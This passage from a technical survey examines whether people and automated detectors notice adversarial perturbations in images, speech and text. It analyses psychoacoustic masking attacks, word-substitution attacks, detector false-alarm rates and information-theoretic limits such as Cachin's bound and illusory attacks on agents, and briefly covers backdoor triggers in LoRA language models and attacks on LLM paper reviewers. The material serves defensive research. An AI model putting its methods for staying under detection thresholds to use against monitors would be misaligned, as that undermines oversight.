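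The models' criteria for calling a portrait generated were less dependable. People of every age showed little bias toward either answer. Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also called 23% of the real ones generated, while GPT-5.6 Sol leaned somewhat toward calling portraits real. When the team changed the labelled examples shown before the test, an average of about a quarter of each model's answers changed at least once over six runs, though some of this was ordinary variation between runs.

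Other models are extremely cautious about calling images fake, as GPT-4o was with AdvPP. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), four models judged images of the kind people submit in legal disputes, such as photographs of damaged goods. None of them called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from the generator that was hardest to detect. The 136 human participants were close to chance on the two hardest generators.

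A model can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In a forced-choice task, Salamon and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 one real and one generated face and asked which was generated. When the generated face came from Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 picked it only 21% of the time, whereas a judge that saw no difference would score about 50%. Gemini 2.5 evidently responded to some difference but usually took the generated face for the photograph. SCOOTER tests whether altered images look more real than real ones, which guards against calling such a result equivalence.

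Results on generated portraits may not carry over to altered photographs, where most of the picture can be genuine. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to detect local edits in photographs, rewarding it for accepting untouched photographs and for marking the edited area in altered ones. It detected edits more accurately than the four specialised systems they compared it with. The edits included generated patches and face manipulation, but they did not test frontier models or adversarial attacks.

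Detection by models also seems to be a matter of degree. *OddGridBench* (2026) tested 19 models on finding the one item in a grid that differed slightly from the rest. Their accuracy rose gradually as the difference grew, but averages over many grids cannot rule out a sharp threshold for each grid.

### Quality metrics that favour the most obvious attack

The eight quality measures put the attacks in nearly the reverse of the human ranking. For each measure, the best attack received five points and the worst none. Natural Color Fool came first with 31 points, although people found its images the easiest to spot. AdvPP came second to last.

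Part of this reversal may come from the number of images. The team could use only the images that fooled the classifier, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 241 for AdvPP. The Fréchet distance, which compares the distribution of network features in two sets of images, tends to be larger when one set is small. The distance from the real images was 147 for Natural Color Fool and 1,865 for AdvPP. Some of the other measures depend on how much of the real set the altered images cover, which also favours an attack with more images.

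A second analysis avoids this problem by using measures that compare each altered image with its own original. Fazlija and colleagues checked 15 of these measures, including LPIPS, against the average human rating of each image. TOPIQ, a learned quality score, performed best overall. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and 0.14 or less for each of the other four attacks.

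In some of these cases, the ratings are too noisy for a fair test of the measures. Natural Color Fool's images had fewer than two ratings each on average, so even a perfect measure could not have matched them closely. AdvPP's images had about ten each, so TOPIQ's correlation of 0.10 there is more informative. The measures also score each image by its distance from an original that the viewers never saw, and the size of a change doesn't determine whether the result looks natural.

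### Limits of the result

All the main attacks targeted one classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand L∞ perturbations of 4/255. An attacker usually has to change an image more to fool a defended model than an ordinary one, so the same methods might produce less visible changes against ordinary models. The team found almost no relation between how visible the changes to an image were and whether it also fooled four ordinary classifiers. But they made all those images to fool the defended model, so this result does not show how visible the changes would be if an attack targeted an ordinary classifier.

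The attacks also used settings from the original papers or code. Those settings often favour fooling the classifier, and nobody tuned them to make the changes less visible. The results therefore show that six attacks failed in their usual form, but not that unrestricted attacks must be visible.

The viewers were probably more alert than ordinary people scrolling through pictures. They knew they were looking for modified images, half of the images were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. The comprehension check also removed people who were poor at spotting edits; 16 of the 128 people invited to the first experiment failed it. The participants' median age was 29, and they used their own screens, so the ratings may not represent other groups or viewing conditions.

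The choice of real images may also have made the altered ones easier to spot. The team removed photographs with filters, watermarks, borders or visible noise. Pictures online often have these features, and a recoloured image would stand out less among them. AdvPP and DiffAttack also generated square images 256 and 224 pixels wide, while the real photographs mostly kept their original dimensions, so shape or sharpness may have given some of the altered images away.

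The margin sets another sharp boundary, this time on the average rating, so a true gap of 0.19 counts as imperceptible and one of 0.21 does not. An average rating, like average accuracy, can also hide a few obvious failures. For example, if everyone rated one altered image in fifteen −2 and the rest averaged 0.92, the same as real images, the gap would be about 0.19, which is inside the margin.

Conversely, if 57% of AdvPP's images looked just as real as the untouched photographs and everyone rated the other 43% at −2, the average would still be −0.52. An attacker who could recognise and discard that 43% would then have an attack that people could not detect.

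### From ratings to detection curves

The team released the individual ratings, which contain much more information than the averages. A five-point scale allows four cut-offs for calling an image altered. The strictest counts only ratings of −2 as "altered", the next counts −2 and −1, and the loosest counts everything except +2. At each cut-off, the share of altered images called altered is the hit rate, and the share of real images called altered is the false-alarm rate. The four pairs of rates show how the hit rate rises with the false-alarm rate, and they can also be used to check the bell-curve model behind d′.

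With the rough d′ of 0.9 for AdvPP, viewers who wrongly flag 5% of real images would flag about 23% of AdvPP's images, and viewers who wrongly flag 20% of real images would flag about 52% of AdvPP's.

A fuller model would give each person j a cut-off cjk for each rating k, and each image i a strength vi, the amount of evidence that it is altered:

P(person j rates image i at k or below) = Φ(vi − cjk)

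Fitting this model to the ratings would separate the effect of harsh raters from that of conspicuous images. It would also show whether AdvPP's images all look slightly suspicious or whether some look real and others obviously altered. With about ten ratings per image, the estimate for each image would be rough, but the spread across images should be clear.

Plotting detection against the size of a change also requires a measure of size. SCOOTER ran each attack at only one setting, but SemanticAdv shifts hue and saturation by different amounts in different images, and anyone can calculate these shifts from the released files. The 422 SemanticAdv images have about 3,700 ratings. Sorting the images into four groups by the size of the shift would leave about 900 ratings per group, enough for a first curve.

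That curve could mislead if the photographs that needed a large shift to fool the classifier also differ in other ways, such as having stronger original colours. A new experiment could avoid this by applying several sizes of shift to the same photographs and showing each participant only one version of each.

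## Noticing altered speech and text

Speech recognisers and text classifiers also have adversarial examples, and researchers often use a single number to limit the changes to the input. The number is usually a level in decibels for sound, and a count of changed words or a similarity score for text.

### Why a decibel limit is a poor guide

A digital recording is a list of samples, each of which gives the strength of the sound wave at one instant. An L∞ limit caps the change to any sample. Many papers on speech express that cap relative to the recording's loudest sample:

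distortion = 20 log₁₀(largest change / largest sample)

Vadillo and Santana (2020) report in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* that earlier papers treated any perturbation below −32 dB as acceptable. At that level, the largest change is about a fortieth of the largest sample.

The formula takes one value from the speech and one from the perturbation, so it doesn't measure the noise's timing or pitch. Suppose the loudest sample in a spoken word is 20,000, and the samples in the pause after it stay below 50. Noise that peaks at 500 meets the −32 dB limit whether it falls in the word or the pause. The word may drown it out, but in the pause the noise is ten times as strong as anything else.

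Pitch affects whether listeners notice a perturbation, because a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, much as texture hides noise in a photograph. Because of this effect, called auditory masking, the same perturbation can be inaudible in one recording and obvious in another.

### Hiding noise under the masking threshold

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) introduced attacks that use a model of hearing to keep the added sound below the level people can hear. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used the same principle to make Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, transcribe 1,000 recordings as completely different sentences of their choosing.

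Their method cuts a recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and measures the sound level at each frequency k. Each strong peak raises the level that other sounds nearby must reach to be heard. Combining these effects with the faintest level people can hear in silence gives a masking threshold θ(k). A perturbation with level p(k) should be inaudible if p(k) ≤ θ(k) at every frequency. The attack then minimises

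transcription error + α × average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

The first term measures how far the recogniser is from producing the attacker's sentence. The second counts only the decibels above the threshold at each frequency, so if the threshold is 40 dB, a perturbation at 38 dB adds nothing and one at 43 dB adds 3. The program raises the weight α while the attack succeeds and lowers it when the attack fails. An L∞ cap applies only in the first stage, which finds a small starting perturbation. After that, the perturbation can grow in L∞ norm while becoming harder to hear.

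The masking threshold adapts to the recording, but it is still a sharp boundary. The attack also enforces it only on average. With 1,025 frequencies per window, a single frequency that exceeds its threshold by 30 dB raises the average excess by only 0.03 dB.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of three listening tasks with 20 questions. The table compares the masked attack with an earlier attack that limited only the L∞ norm.

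| Task and answer | Untouched speech | Earlier attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: "contains noise" | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Original and altered clip: picked the original as more natural | – | 82% | 66% |
| Two clips: "not identical" | 15% | 76% | 24% |

The masked attack was clearly much harder to hear. The paper calls it "effectively imperceptible", mainly because the difference between 23% and 19% is not statistically significant. But each task had only about 500 answers, and if they were split equally among the three kinds of clip, the true gap could be from about −5 to +13 percentage points.

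In the second task, a forced choice, listeners scored 66%, so they could often hear the change. That score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.58, compared with only 0.14 in the single-clip task. For the earlier attack, both tasks give about 1.3. The wording of the first question may be one reason for the difference, since a listener can hear that a voice sounds slightly wrong without calling this background noise.

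Qin and colleagues also made attacks that survive the echoes of a simulated room. These attacks require stronger perturbations, and listeners heard noise in 83% of the altered clips even with masking. They heard noise in 6% of the untouched clips, down from 19% in the first experiment. As in the SCOOTER experiments, people were less suspicious of untouched items when the altered ones were obvious.

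### Quiet and loud recordings under the same limit

Vadillo and Santana tested the −32 dB limit. They used one-second recordings of commands such as "yes" and "stop", and for each command they built perturbations meant to work on any recording of it. For every spoken command, about 90% or more of the altered clips met the limit, and the average distortion was below −40 dB.

Eighteen people took an ABX test, in which they heard the original and the altered clip in either order, then heard one of them again and said which it was. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each listener judged six sets of clips, all from one loudness level.

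| Loudness of the original | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38–72% |

The limit therefore allowed noise that people almost always heard in quiet recordings. Vadillo and Santana conclude that listeners could not distinguish the loud clips from the originals, but an interval that reaches 72% is also consistent with a noticeable difference.

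The listeners also rated single clips for naturalness, from 1 for a clear artificial disturbance to 5 for none. Among quiet clips, 86.9% of the altered ones scored 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the untouched ones. Among loud clips, the altered ones scored 4 or 5 slightly more often than the originals. Listeners still named about 94% of all commands correctly. The journal version of the study, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), had 36 listeners and reached the same conclusion about distortion measures.

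*On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* proposes comparing average levels as well as peaks, and measuring the spoken part and the background separately. This can change which clip counts as worse. On the paper's demonstration page, a clip at −32 dB by the usual measure scores −7 dB by the new one, while another at −25 dB scores −9 dB.

Some attacks below −32 dB may still be inaudible, because these results come from perturbations that work on many recordings. Vadillo and Santana chose them because perturbations tailored to a single recording seemed to them "undoubtedly imperceptible". A perturbation for many recordings has to be stronger, and it can't be timed to the loud moments of each one.

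### Asking a more sensitive question

In a reversal of the usual attack, an earlier team distorted spoken commands so that people seemed to hear only noise but a speech recogniser could still decode them. None of the listeners could write down the words, and the team reported that listeners did not even believe the clips were speech.

In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) made new clips by the same method and ran five experiments, each with 100 recruits. In the first, people heard a distorted phrase played forwards and backwards and chose the version that contained English. The two versions had the same length, loudness and mix of frequencies. Participants chose correctly 70.6% of the time, and 63.8% in a replication that excluded fewer participants. When other people judged one clip at a time, they called 63.0% of the forward clips speech and 38.5% of the reversed ones.

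These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.77 for the pairs (0.50 in the replication) and 0.62 for single clips, so a yes/no question revealed about as much as a forced choice. Asking people for a full transcription had hidden what they could hear.

Listeners also understood some of the content. After hearing a familiar phrase without its last word, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", they chose the right ending from two options 67.6% of the time. Seeing the options beforehand could have helped them know what to listen for, so another group saw the options only after the clip finished. This group was right 69.8% of the time on trials where they played the clip just once.

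In the last experiment, people heard sums such as "six minus two" and chose between two answers. They scored 64.6%. Someone who caught only "minus" could improve their odds by picking the smaller number, but people still scored 67.8% on the trials where that strategy gives the wrong answer. Lepori and Firestone take this as evidence that people understood whole messages. That is plausible for some clips, but someone who understood 29% of the sums and guessed the rest would also score 64.6%.

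The experiments suggest that people may realise when they are under an attack that hides speech in noise. But the participants knew that some clips contained hidden English, and someone who hears a burst of noise at home would not have that hint, so the experiments are better evidence of what people can hear than of what they would report.

### Recent studies of sound

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) applies the masking threshold more cautiously than earlier work, in attacks on software that removes background noise from speech. People had still heard earlier masked attacks, so the researchers lowered every threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They also enforced the threshold at each frequency instead of penalising the average excess. In a small ABX study, audio and multimedia experts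 generally could not hear the noise, though results varied between listeners and clips. The attacks made the software's output unintelligible, but listeners found attempts to make it produce a chosen sentence less convincing.

This suggests that a strict masking limit can keep some attacks very hard to hear. It doesn't justify the decibel limit, which researchers still use. *TransferBreaker* (2026) limits the perturbation's energy to about 1/500 of the speech's and spreads it evenly over time. The paper acknowledges that the noise may be faintly audible in pauses, where there is no speech to mask it.

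Other recent attacks don't need to be inaudible. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) uses masking but aims only to leave a recording usable, with noise comparable to a café or street. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) edited videos to include a synthetic voice stating a wrong answer. Even when most people didn't notice the voice, the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave that answer 25.1% of the time, up from 18.3% without the attack.

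*Dompteur* (2021) describes a speech recogniser designed to protect itself by forcing attackers to make changes that people can hear. Listeners compared the altered clips with an untouched reference, and the paper concludes that the design succeeded.

### Why a changed word has no natural size

A colour value can change by one level out of 255, and a sound sample by an equally small step, but a word is either the same or different. Anyone who compares an altered sentence with the original will see the change, so it is more useful to ask what people notice without the original.

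Consider the sentence "The film was never dull" and three ways of changing one word:

- "The movie was never dull" reads naturally and means the same.
- "The film was often dull" reads naturally and means the opposite.
- "The film was never matte" uses a synonym for the wrong sense of "dull" and sounds odd.

Each of the three sentences has one changed word, so a limit on the number of changed words treats them alike. Counting changed letters doesn't help either, because changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "not" becomes "now". Researchers also compute similarity scores by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between the two lists. Such a score can be high for texts that share a topic and most of their words, even if they contradict each other.

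### What readers of altered reviews noticed

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine attacks that replace words in film and business reviews. Each of the 378 participants read five altered and five unaltered texts of up to 50 words, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. For each text, they said whether the review was positive or negative and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

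Readers suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the untouched ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.05. They suspected texts more often when more words had been altered. When told how many words had changed, they found 52.38% of the changed words. Random guessing would find 20% if a fifth of the words had changed.

The table shows six of the attacks.

| Attack | Suspected | Sentiment labelled correctly |
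|---|---|---|
| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 86.8% |
| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| Untouched texts | 21.4% | 88.8% |

How suspicious an altered text looks is a poor guide to whether its meaning has changed. TextFooler usually preserved the sentiment but often aroused suspicion. BAE aroused less suspicion, but readers labelled the sentiment of its texts little better than chance. If an attack changes "never dull" to "often dull", a classifier that now calls the review negative is right, so the attack hasn't fooled it.

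All nine attacks ran with their inventors' default settings, including any built-in similarity limits. Readers who saw both versions still rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.11 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. This is good evidence that the default limits don't adequately preserve meaning, although stricter ones might.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also argue that automatic grammar checkers can't replace readers. A checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who saw both versions said that the attack had added errors in 40.6%. Two other findings on grammar are puzzling. Readers seemed less suspicious of texts with errors, and they reported fewer errors as more words changed, while the checker found more. The researchers asked readers whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. Both findings would make sense if the analysis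 counted "yes" as reporting an error.

### Longer texts and other aims

Alterations may be unusually easy to find in short reviews, since a few strange words are probably more conspicuous in 50 words than in a whole paper. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. People found synonym swaps hard to spot in the papers, even after being told about the attack and asked to find the altered paragraph.

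Whether people notice a change also depends on its type. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 people tried to pick out which of five texts contained a trigger, a feature that makes a tampered model misbehave. When the trigger was the topic of the text, they did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. An inserted sentence was easier to identify because it didn't fit the text around it, and rewriting it to fit helped to hide it. These studies limit how far the 60% figure applies, but they don't refute it, because they used different texts, tasks and kinds of alteration.

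Some attackers do not need their alterations to go unnoticed. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) studies abusive posts whose lettering has been manipulated to get past automated moderation while remaining readable to people. For these posts, the relevant question is whether readers recognise the message, not whether they notice the tampering.

To persuade people, a fake review must read naturally and convey the intended meaning. If suspicion and labelling were independent in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers would accept as human-written and correctly label about 29% of the altered texts, compared with 70% of the unaltered ones. The two judgements are probably related, because readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear and only 25.5% of the clearest. The team has published the individual answers, so anyone can count how many altered texts passed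 both tests.

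## Automated detectors and the limits on any test

Software can also look for altered inputs and can pick up traces that people miss. A detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when it passes a cut-off. The score might measure how much a classifier's answer changes after a slight blur, or how unusual the image's features are inside the network. Signal detection theory describes human viewers in the same way, so hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ apply to detectors too. Machine-learning papers usually call the two rates the true-positive and false-positive rates.

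### The operating curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every cut-off. If the detector's score carries no information, the two rates are always equal and the curve is a diagonal line.

Many papers report only the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen altered input scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one, so it equals the detector's accuracy in a two-alternative forced-choice test. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives an average area of 0.94 for the detector EPS-AD at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, and a notably lower area at 4/255. If the scores of altered and untouched images follow bell curves of equal width, even an area of 0.94 means a hit rate of 71% at 5% false alarms, 45% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%.

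### How detection depends on size and attack

*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that runs each input through copies of the model saved during training and examines how the loss changes from copy to copy. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught over 97% of adversarial examples in every setting tested. Rates this close to 100% cannot show where detection starts to fail as perturbations shrink.

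*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) used a smaller L∞ budget of 3/255 and a much stricter target of 0.1% false alarms. Its detector averages three scores computed from the internal features of CLIP, and a second classifier must confirm each alarm. Wan and Yang set the cut-offs of all the detectors on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted false alarms on another 100,000. The table gives hit rates for projected gradient descent (PGD), for a variant that optimises a different measure of the classifier's error (APGD-DLR), and for AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

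| Detector | False alarms per 100,000 | PGD | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 53 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 0.3% |
| CSR | 99 | 76.6% | 18.6% | 99.0% |
| TTP | 89 | 95.6% | 59.1% | 99.6% |
| VoteAlign | 27 | 99.97% | 99.5% | 100% |

All the attacks had the same norm bound, yet CSR's detection rate ranged from 19% to 99%. The norm is no better a guide to what these detectors flag than to what people notice. VoteAlign missed one of 3,066 successful PGD attacks, but it had been trained on PGD attacks of the same size. The attacks were also designed to fool only the classifier, so the results don't show how well VoteAlign would detect attacks designed to evade it as well.

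The false-alarm rate also depends on which untouched images a detector receives. With a cut-off set on ImageNet, the detector GeoLID flagged 57% of the untouched satellite images in the EuroSAT collection. Resetting the cut-off on satellite images cut this to 0.2%, but the hit rate fell from 84% to 29%.

Larger perturbation budgets can be harder to defend against. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's margin, the gap between its two highest class scores. If a small perturbation can change the margin only slightly, an image whose label has just flipped must still have a small margin. The detector therefore flags every input with a margin below some limit. A larger budget requires a higher limit, so the detector also flags more ordinary images.

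On CIFAR-10 with a standard network, the detector caught every successful attack at every budget tested. But its false-alarm rate rose from about 15% at an L2 budget of 0.05 to about 93% at 0.5, the budget that RobustBench uses. Adversarial training of the classifier cut the false-alarm rate at 0.5 to 32% while keeping the hit rate at 99% or more. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers and combines two scores. As the budget grew, one score usually got better at separating altered images from untouched ones, while the other often got worse.

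### Methods from steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary file, for example by changing some pixel values by one level. Steganalysis tries to detect such messages, often by checking whether the relationships between neighbouring pixels match those in untouched photographs. An adversarial perturbation is also a weak signal added to an image, so the same tools can be used to look for it.

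*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) adapts steganalysis detectors by estimating which pixels an attacker would probably have changed. Because the attacker's target is unknown, the method generates attacks towards several random categories to find which pixels they alter. It then gives those pixels more weight in the detector's statistics.

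Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, used a neural network designed for steganalysis to detect adversarial perturbations. Such networks avoid the averaging steps common in image classifiers, which would erase the faint signal. They measured hit rates at a 5% false-alarm rate and noted that a barely visible perturbation may still be statistically detectable, a caveat that applies to every study of visibility. However, attackers can also use steganography to hide their perturbations better, and the paper concluded that these tools help the attacker more than the defender.

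### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is altered, and a detector flags 90% of altered inputs and 1% of untouched ones. In a million inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 altered inputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 untouched ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are altered, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

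πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

In an experiment where half of the inputs are altered, 98.9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Its operating curve is identical in both cases, because the detection rate is measured only on altered inputs and the false-alarm rate only on unaltered ones. For half of its alarms to be correct when one input in 10,000 is an attack, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%.

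VoteAlign's rate of 27 false alarms per 100,000 would produce 270 false alarms in the million inputs, alongside about 100 correct ones, so 27% of its alarms would be correct. At the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-alarm rate, 21% would be correct. A human reviewer could manage that queue, unlike one in which fewer than 1% of alarms are correct.

Adding a second check removes fewer false alarms than its own error rate suggests. VoteAlign's second classifier, used alone, wrongly flags only about one ordinary image in 2,000. If its errors were independent of the first stage's, it would remove nearly all of the false alarms. In ten retrained versions of the detector, it removed 62% on average, so the two stages tend to wrongly flag the same images.

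### A limit on every test

Some perturbations are hard for any observer to detect, however good the observer is. Let P be the probability distribution of untouched inputs and Q the distribution of altered ones. Any fixed test flags some set A of possible inputs, so its false-alarm rate F is P(A) and its hit rate H is Q(A). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take for any set A. Therefore

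H − F ≤ TV

The best test flags every input that is more probable under Q than under P. Adding randomness does not help, because a randomised test is an average of fixed ones.

TV is hard to calculate for long sequences of observations, so theorists often use the KL divergence instead. This is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over untouched inputs x. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distributions are identical.

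Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, uses the fact that processing data cannot increase this divergence. A test reduces each input to a yes or no, so the divergence between its answers on untouched and altered inputs cannot exceed the divergence between the inputs themselves:

F ln(F/H) + (1 − F) ln((1 − F)/(1 − H)) ≤ KL

The left side is at least 2(H − F)². To see this, hold F fixed and increase H from F. Both expressions start at zero. The left side grows at the rate (H − F)/(H(1 − H)), and 2(H − F)² grows at the rate 4(H − F). Since H(1 − H) is never more than 1/4, the left side grows at least as fast. For the best test, H − F equals TV, and so

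H − F ≤ TV ≤ √(KL/2)

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits H − F to √(0.02/2) = 0.1, so a test with 5% false alarms can detect at most 15% of altered inputs. KL values add across independent observations, so 50 such inputs give a total of 1 nat and raise the limit on H − F to 0.71.

| Highest hit rate at 5% false alarms | One input, KL = 0.02 | 50 inputs, KL = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from √(KL/2) | 15% | 76% |
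| Limit from Cachin's inequality | 11% | 71% |
| Best test if the evidence follows two equal bell curves | 7% | 41% |

The last row shows that the limits can be generous. For bell curves of equal width, KL is d′²/2, so 0.02 nats corresponds to a d′ of 0.2. Fifty observations multiply d′ by √50, to 1.4. An attacker who is nearly undetectable in one attempt may therefore be easy to catch after many.

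The values add up in this way only if all 50 inputs are altered and each provides independent evidence, so they do not add up when one image is tested 50 times. Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, describe a detector that repeatedly makes small random changes to an image and checks the classifier's response until the accumulated evidence passes an upper or a lower cut-off. Stopping at that point can save computation on easy cases, but the limit for a single image still applies.

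The limit holds for any observer who has only the input, whether a person, a specialised detector or a general model such as GPT-4o acting as a judge. It does not protect an attacker from someone who also has the original, because a computer can compare the two files and find any difference, which makes TV equal to 1.

### Illusory attacks

Cachin imagines a prisoner sending messages to another prisoner while a warden reads each one and decides whether it contains hidden text. He calls a hiding method ε-secure if the KL divergence between the distributions of innocent and altered messages is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. He warns that the guarantee is only as good as the model of innocent messages. An encrypted message looks like random bits, so it would be perfectly hidden if innocent messages were random bits too, but a warden would not let prisoners exchange random bits.

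Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply this definition to software agents that act step by step, such as a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The attacker changes what the agent observes. An ε-illusory attack is the one that does the most damage while keeping the divergence small:

minimise the agent's expected reward, subject to KL(normal sequences ‖ attacked sequences) ≤ ε

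The sequences contain all of the agent's observations and actions. Limiting each observation separately would not be enough, because every frame can look normal while the motion between frames is physically impossible. An attack with ε = 0 is a perfect illusory attack.

The paper's simplest example has a single step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses an action, and its reward depends on both. Without an attack, its expected reward is 1. An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state, which cuts the expected reward to 0, but the agent then sees A two thirds of the time instead of one third.

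After one episode, this is weak evidence. TV is 1/3, and KL is (1/3) ln 2, or 0.23 nats, which gives √(KL/2) = 0.34, so the general limit is almost exact here. (Franzmeyer and colleagues report a KL of about 0.11 for their unrestricted attack, which does not match this calculation.) After 20 episodes, an agent that raises an alarm if it sees A at least 11 times would have a hit rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 4%.

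A perfect illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half of the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack, so these observations would not reveal the attack over any number of episodes. To remain undetectable, the attacker has to show the true state a third of the time, which raises the agent's expected reward from 0 to 1/6.

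### Tests with detectors and people

Franzmeyer and colleagues also attacked agents in four standard simulations. They trained an anomaly detector on normal episodes and set its cut-off so that it falsely flagged about 3% of normal episodes. Each cell shows the share of episodes flagged, followed by the agent's average reward.

| Simulation | No attack | Conventional attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
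|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

The conventional and ε-illusory attacks had the same norm budget of 0.2 per step, but the detector caught nearly all of the conventional attacks and almost none of the ε-illusory ones. The perfect illusory attack had a budget five times as large and was no easier to detect. It first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, which is equally likely to occur naturally. It then shows what the agent's actions would have led to from that position, so the agent sees a consistent episode that differs from the real one.

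In most of the simulations, the ε-illusory attack did less damage than the conventional one, but on CartPole it did nearly as much. Anyone watching the real pole would see it fall, but the agent receives only the observations the attacker supplies.

The detector flagged 3.1% of normal HalfCheetah episodes but none of the attacked ones. With about 1,000 episodes of each kind, this difference is too large to be chance, so the two kinds must have different distributions. A rule that also flagged episodes that look unusually normal might catch some of these attacks. Another detector might also do better, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to the sensitivity of this one.

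They then showed ten people a video of a normal pendulum or cart, followed by short clips, and asked whether the system in each clip was the same as in the first video. People answered "different" for 34% of the normal clips, 81% of the clips with the conventional attack and 32% of the clips with the ε-illusory attack. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 for the conventional attack and about zero for the illusory one.

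Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that people could not detect the illusory attacks, because people's answers did not differ significantly between attacked and normal clips. But with little more than 100 answers for each kind of clip, a true gap of ten percentage points would also fit the data. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, which gave people little evidence to judge from.

### Small norms and large divergences

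A small norm does not guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose one corner pixel is always black (value 0) in ordinary photographs, and an attack changes it to 1. The norm of this change is tiny, but the altered images never have the value 0 there, so KL is infinite and a detector can catch every one. Conversely, mirroring every photograph in a collection changes most pixel values, often by a lot, but KL is zero if mirrored scenes are just as common as the originals.

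A model that Bonnet and colleagues use shows what happens between these extremes. It treats the part of a pixel's value that the surrounding pixels do not predict as random, with mean 0 and variance σ². Changing the pixel by ℓ levels moves the mean to ℓ. For two bell curves with the same variance, the divergence is

KL = ℓ² / (2σ²)

A change of one level contributes 2 nats in a smooth sky with σ = 0.5 but only 0.005 nats in foliage with σ = 10. If the pixels are independent, changing 400 of them by one level gives 800 nats in the sky and 2 in the foliage, although the two perturbations have the same Lp norm for every p. Noise is therefore harder for software to detect in textured regions, as it is for people.

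This calculation assumes the detector knows the pattern of changes. When the pattern varies from image to image, Q is a mixture over the possible patterns, and the KL divergence can be much lower. The calculation also assumes that pixels are independent, which is not true of real images, so the model is better for comparing regions than for calculating the true divergence.

Detector results give a firmer number, because Cachin's inequality can also be used to calculate a minimum KL from any observed hit rate and false-alarm rate. For PGD attacks at 3/255, VoteAlign's rates imply a KL of at least 8 nats, or about 6 after allowing for sampling error in the hit rate. A KL of 0.02 nats would keep detection below 15%. These perturbations change each colour value by at most three levels, but they greatly alter the statistics of the images.

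### Why KL is hard to estimate

A successful detector proves that KL is large. If a detector fails, KL may still be large, because another detector might use a difference that the first one missed. To prove that KL is small, a researcher would have to know how probable every image is in both the untouched and the altered collections.

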